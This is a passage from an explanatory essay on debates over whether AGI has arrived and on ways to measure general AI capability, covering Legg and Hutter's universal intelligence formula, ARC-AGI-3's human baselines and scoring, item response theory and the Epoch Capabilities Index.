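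Hassabis uses a very demanding definition, under which AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them. No individual has all these abilities, so Chen's second step is a strong objection to this definition. That objection doesn't apply to most of the abilities Hassabis lists, though, because nearly everyone can learn from a few examples and remember what happened last month. AI reasoning has improved a great deal since he spoke, but the weaknesses in memory and continuous learning remain.

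LeCun has a more fundamental objection. He said that language is easy, and that systems that can pass a bar exam still don't cope with the real world, which is why there are no domestic robots. In his view, an agent has to predict the consequences of an action before it acts, which requires a "world model", an internal simulation of cause and effect. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one from video that would predict what happens to objects and people without predicting every pixel.

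GPT-6 Astra's overflowing sink is the sort of failure LeCun had in mind. Chen and his co-authors reply that a system has a world model if it can say what would happen under different conditions, and language models can often do that. Both may be right. A model that can explain what an open tap does may still fail to use that knowledge when controlling a robot. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human level is a prediction about methods, and today's systems no longer test it cleanly because they also train on pictures and sound.

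Leaders of rival AI companies see the same technology very differently. According to Kahn, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that we are already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence. These leaders run companies that depend on their view of AI being right, so their confidence is not much evidence either way.

### Is AGI the wrong question?

Some researchers would rather not ask whether AGI has arrived. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the Nature article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities. If so, AI has reached it in one sense and not in another, and further experiments won't produce a single answer. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, notes on Daily Nous that Chen and his co-authors assume that people have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody does, then set it aside.

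Definitions of AGI also differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a sample of them. Marcus's 2022 definition requires flexible intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Another requires AI to be better than the smartest people at every cognitive skill. A system could meet Marcus's definition and still fall far short of the other.

In London, Bill Dally objected that AI should do what people are bad at and leave them the rest, so he wasn't interested in whether it could replace them everywhere. This is a reasonable goal for an engineer, but it doesn't tell anyone what AI can already do, and other companies are trying to replace people regardless. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence depends on cooperation and on having a body,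 so comparing an isolated machine with an isolated person leaves out both. That is true of how people become intelligent, but an employer can still compare what people and machines produce.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Even if an AI were brilliant at discovering drugs, the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. If they are right, when AI crosses some threshold of intelligence is a poor guide to when its effects will arrive.

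They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers reject most papers by people too, so a human comparison group would make this result more informative. But the result is consistent with METR's finding that none of the AI tests that models designed were useful. The gap helps explain why the definitions lead to such different answers, because definitions based on exam-style questions will favour AI more than those based on whole jobs.

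Todd agrees that the term causes confusion but thinks the human level still matters. He argues that AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a huge number of new workers and might speed up economic growth and science far beyond any past rate. He suggests asking about specific milestones instead, such as whether AI can automate all of an AI company's coding, then its research, then most remote jobs. None had happened when he wrote in early 2026. He put the chance that AI could automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%.

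## Can general capability be measured on one scale?

Google DeepMind's ability profile and Todd's milestones avoid giving a system a single score for general intelligence. Other researchers want one because it would show how far apart two systems are and how fast AI is improving. They have tried a mathematical formula, a measure of how efficiently a system learns, and a statistical index that combines many benchmarks. Only the measure of learning efficiency has a human level built into it.

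### Does general intelligence exist?

A single scale needs something general to measure, but in December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

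LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, since he objected to calling the human level "general". He also calculated that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. He assumed that the optic nerve carries a million on-or-off signals, and defined a visual task as a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. There are about 10^301,030 patterns, and so 2^(10^301,030) possible rules. Describing every connection in a brain takes roughly 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those rules.

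The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are random lists of answers with no pattern. No machine that fits in the visible universe could implement more than a tiny share of them either, so the calculation doesn't help compare people with AI. Hassabis's standard is too lenient, because even a crude program that tried every possible solution in turn would meet it given unlimited time. A useful scale has to focus on problems with some pattern and give more credit to systems that find the pattern quickly.

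### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had already proposed a scale of this kind with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

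Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which is anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
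- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

This example uses three environments with invented complexities and rewards:

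| Environment | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coin tosses (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pressing two buttons in turn (6 bits) | 1/64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess (20 bits) | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.000001** | **0.0375** |

The chess program still scores far lower, even though it is perfect at the hardest task. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

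Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent reasoning involves preferring simple explanations. Most people say that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average under these weights than one that doesn't.

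Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Establishing an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs, which is practical when the agents are simple learning programs.

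A deeper problem is the choice of reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the programs. This is like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program that defines the game would be very short, so chess would get a large weight and a chess-playing program might score higher than the simple learner. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, but an extra 20 bits cuts the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

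The choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it almost at the top of the scale. The proof puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from the chosen agent's behaviour. Another machine can put AIXI, the theoretical agent that is perfect under the original weights, almost at the bottom. These machines are deliberately contrived, and nobody would use one for a real test. But researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them, and Leike and Hutter describe a failed attempt to find the most natural machine.

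Even with a sensible machine, the weights are open to dispute. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. That objection is reasonable if the purpose is to predict how useful a system will be. Preferring the simplest explanation of some data is good practice, but it doesn't imply that the environments where a system will be used, such as hospitals or building sites, are simple.

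The formula makes no reference to people, so in principle it could rank people, animals and machines without favouring any of them. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. "Human level" would have no special importance on this scale, and nobody knows where it would fall.

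### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system almost any skill by adding practice or built-in knowledge, so testing skill alone reveals little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. If Chen and his co-authors' two equally good chess masters had started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent.

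Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, because an agent misses rewards while it is still learning. But they chose not to count computing power. They wrote that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, for example. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so schooling should matter little. People need about 30 seconds for each puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several interacting steps, and people need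 about five minutes for each puzzle.

The current version is a set of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use a few keys, a click or both, but gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

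### How people set the standard for ARC-AGI-3

The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

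According to *ARC-AGI-3*, "humans can solve 100% of the environments". This means at least one person could complete each game, not that a typical person can complete them all. Perhaps only two of the ten players completed some games, though six or more completed many others.

The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed that level by how many actions they used and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. The formula is:

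level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 25%, and one that uses five times as many gets 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

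*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The human baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed it, so a score of 100% is probably well above the average for the people the foundation tested. For example, an ordinary participant who completed six out of ten games at exactly the baseline, and no levels in the other four, would score 60%.

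### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

| Test | Date | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | standard | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |
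| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives Fable's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

More than 400 people took the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that they averaged about 60%. The best model now scores far higher. Fable's 79% on ARC-AGI-3 would mean that it used about 12% more actions than the baseline if it had completed every level and wasted the same proportion of actions on each. More likely, it matched people on most levels and failed or struggled on some.

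High scores might come from practice, which Chollet wanted to rule out. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times. The foundation suspects that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's working matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, although the prompt didn't give the colour code or mention ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the score of 79%. But developers may still have trained their models on thousands of other small games, in which case the models needed far more practice than people to become quick learners. The people had also had a lifetime of practice with objects, and many had probably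 played video games.

The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at great length before each move without penalty. Testing one of the strongest models on the whole set cost tens of thousands of dollars in March. Someone who values quick or cheap learning would need to compare time and money as well.

### What the adapted setup changes

In the standard setup, the foundation tells every model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for one action at a time and carries the model's reply forward to the next turn. It provides no tools. Developers and researchers often add software to a model, called a harness, that might store its notes, run programs for it or suggest ways to approach a problem. The foundation leaves harnesses out of its official scores because a general intelligence should not need special help with each new kind of task.

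In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few of the benchmark's public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies that its designers had worked out, so the 97.1% partly measured the designers' intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how a model works with its tools. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

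What the 100% score means depends on what the adaptation did. If it helped the model keep track of its own notes, it gave the model something like the memory every human player has, and the score is a fair measure of the system. If it included hints about how such games work, the comparison favours the model, because the human players got none. The foundation verified the run, and an adaptation for one company's models sounds more like technical support than a guide to the games. But the 100% applies only to GPT-6.2 Astra with that software, and the same model scored 70.3% without it.

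The standard setup may also be unfair to models, because they receive each screen as a grid of numbers while people see coloured shapes. The foundation concluded from the Duke experiment that models could read the screens well enough, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. If the paper is right, part of the gap between 70.3% and 100% could come from how a model reads the screen rather than how well it learns.

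Under either setup, the best systems can now work out an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as many people. This is strong evidence against the view that they only repeat what they have seen. This ability is still far short of the foundation's definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games involve no language, no other people and no time pressure, and a player can finish one in minutes, so they don't show whether a system could learn a new job over several weeks.

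### Item response theory

ARC-AGI scores cover one kind of task. Statisticians have a way of putting many different tests on one scale, called item response theory. Psychologists developed it to compare people who had taken different exams. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the test-taker's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and the slope a determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons.

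In the following invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (12%) | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 10 |
| C | (95%) | 73% | 30 |

Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scored 73% on the same test, which puts it 10 points higher. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test must be 10 points above B, at 20. Model C took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it at 30. Because B took both tests, the method can compare A and C, which never took the same test, and place C 30 points ahead.

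### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to published benchmark results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates or the computing power that went into them, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises steadily over time.

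The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks that are equally difficult, at 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for odd problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last row of this table applies the same formula to the record score:

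| Index score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Claude Fable 5.2 set that record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The score is 24 points above GPT-5's, a somewhat larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have risen 17 or 18 points in the 15 months after GPT-5. So Fable does much better than GPT-5 across many benchmarks, and progress has been faster than the earlier trend.

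Fable's index score of 174 does not show whether it is above or below human level. Epoch AI compares the index with an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability, but their scales work differently. IQ tests set the average person at 100 and base the scale on how widely people differ, so an IQ of 130 means that about 2% of people score higher, whereas an index score of 130 means only that a model is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index has no maximum, no zero that means "no ability", and no score that represents human level.

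The size of the steps is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, although in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The formula assumes that equal steps in capability have equal effects on the odds of success. If researchers stretched the top of the scale and adjusted the curves to match, every prediction would stay the same, but a steady rise could become an accelerating one. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than any claim about how far apart they are.

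Translating the index into familiar terms is also risky. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a model scoring 24 points above GPT-5 would have a time horizon about 28 times as long as GPT-5's two hours, or 56 hours. The longest that METR had measured for a public model by November 2026 was 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that a time horizon has a meaning outside the benchmark because it refers to human working time, while the index lacks this meaning because it is designed to combine many benchmarks.

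The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. A specialised system can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks or report only flattering results, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some of the tests itself.

### Do models have a general factor?

To keep things simple, Ho and colleagues measure capability with a single number, though they say outright that capability isn't one quantity. That number still accounts for about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with another built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

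Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Charles Spearman used the term "general factor", or g, for what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. Researchers look for it with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between tests.

The method has given mixed results when applied to AI. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. These findings are partly compatible, because three factors can themselves be correlated, and the number researchers find depends on the tests and models they include.

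Ho and colleagues also found signs of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses pictures. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

A general factor in models may have a different cause from the one in people. Building a larger model or training it on more data improves nearly every skill at once, so all the scores rise together even if the skills are unrelated. Suppose four small models score 20 or 30 on coding and 20 or 30 on history, in every combination, and four large models have the same combinations with every score 50 points higher. Within each group, coding scores don't predict history scores, but across all eight models the correlation between them is 0.96.

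Ilić and Gignac found that larger models, those with more adjustable numbers, scored higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as size increased. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or something closer to school achievement. A fairer test would compare models of similar size that learned from similar amounts of data. Many open models are modified copies of the same few originals, so hundreds of them may count as far fewer independent cases.

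The factor can still be useful. If size and training improve nearly every skill, one number will predict a good deal about a model. But a high score on the factor doesn't establish that the model uses a single ability for everything, or that it has the ability psychologists measure in people.

### Adding a human mark

Researchers could add people to an index like Epoch AI's by giving them the same benchmarks as the models and treating them as another model. They would first have to choose whom to test, because graduates would score differently from a sample of all adults. The index's formula would then have to fit people's scores, which is a harder requirement to meet.

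In the invented example above, one test is easy for models and the other is hard. Suppose the reverse is true for a person, who scores 27% on the "easy" test and 73% on the "hard" one. The first score puts the person at −10 and the second at 30. The average is 10, the same as model B's, although the person and model B have opposite strengths. Real people and models may differ in this way, as they did in Kelly and colleagues' test.

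A single human score on Epoch AI's general index would therefore change whenever Epoch AI changed its mix of benchmarks. Adding more mathematics would lower it relative to the models' scores, and adding more puzzles about space and movement would raise it. Romero and colleagues, who anchor their scales to the world's population, object to norms based on models for a different reason, which is that the population of models changes so fast. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a human score on each would be easier to interpret than one on the general index.
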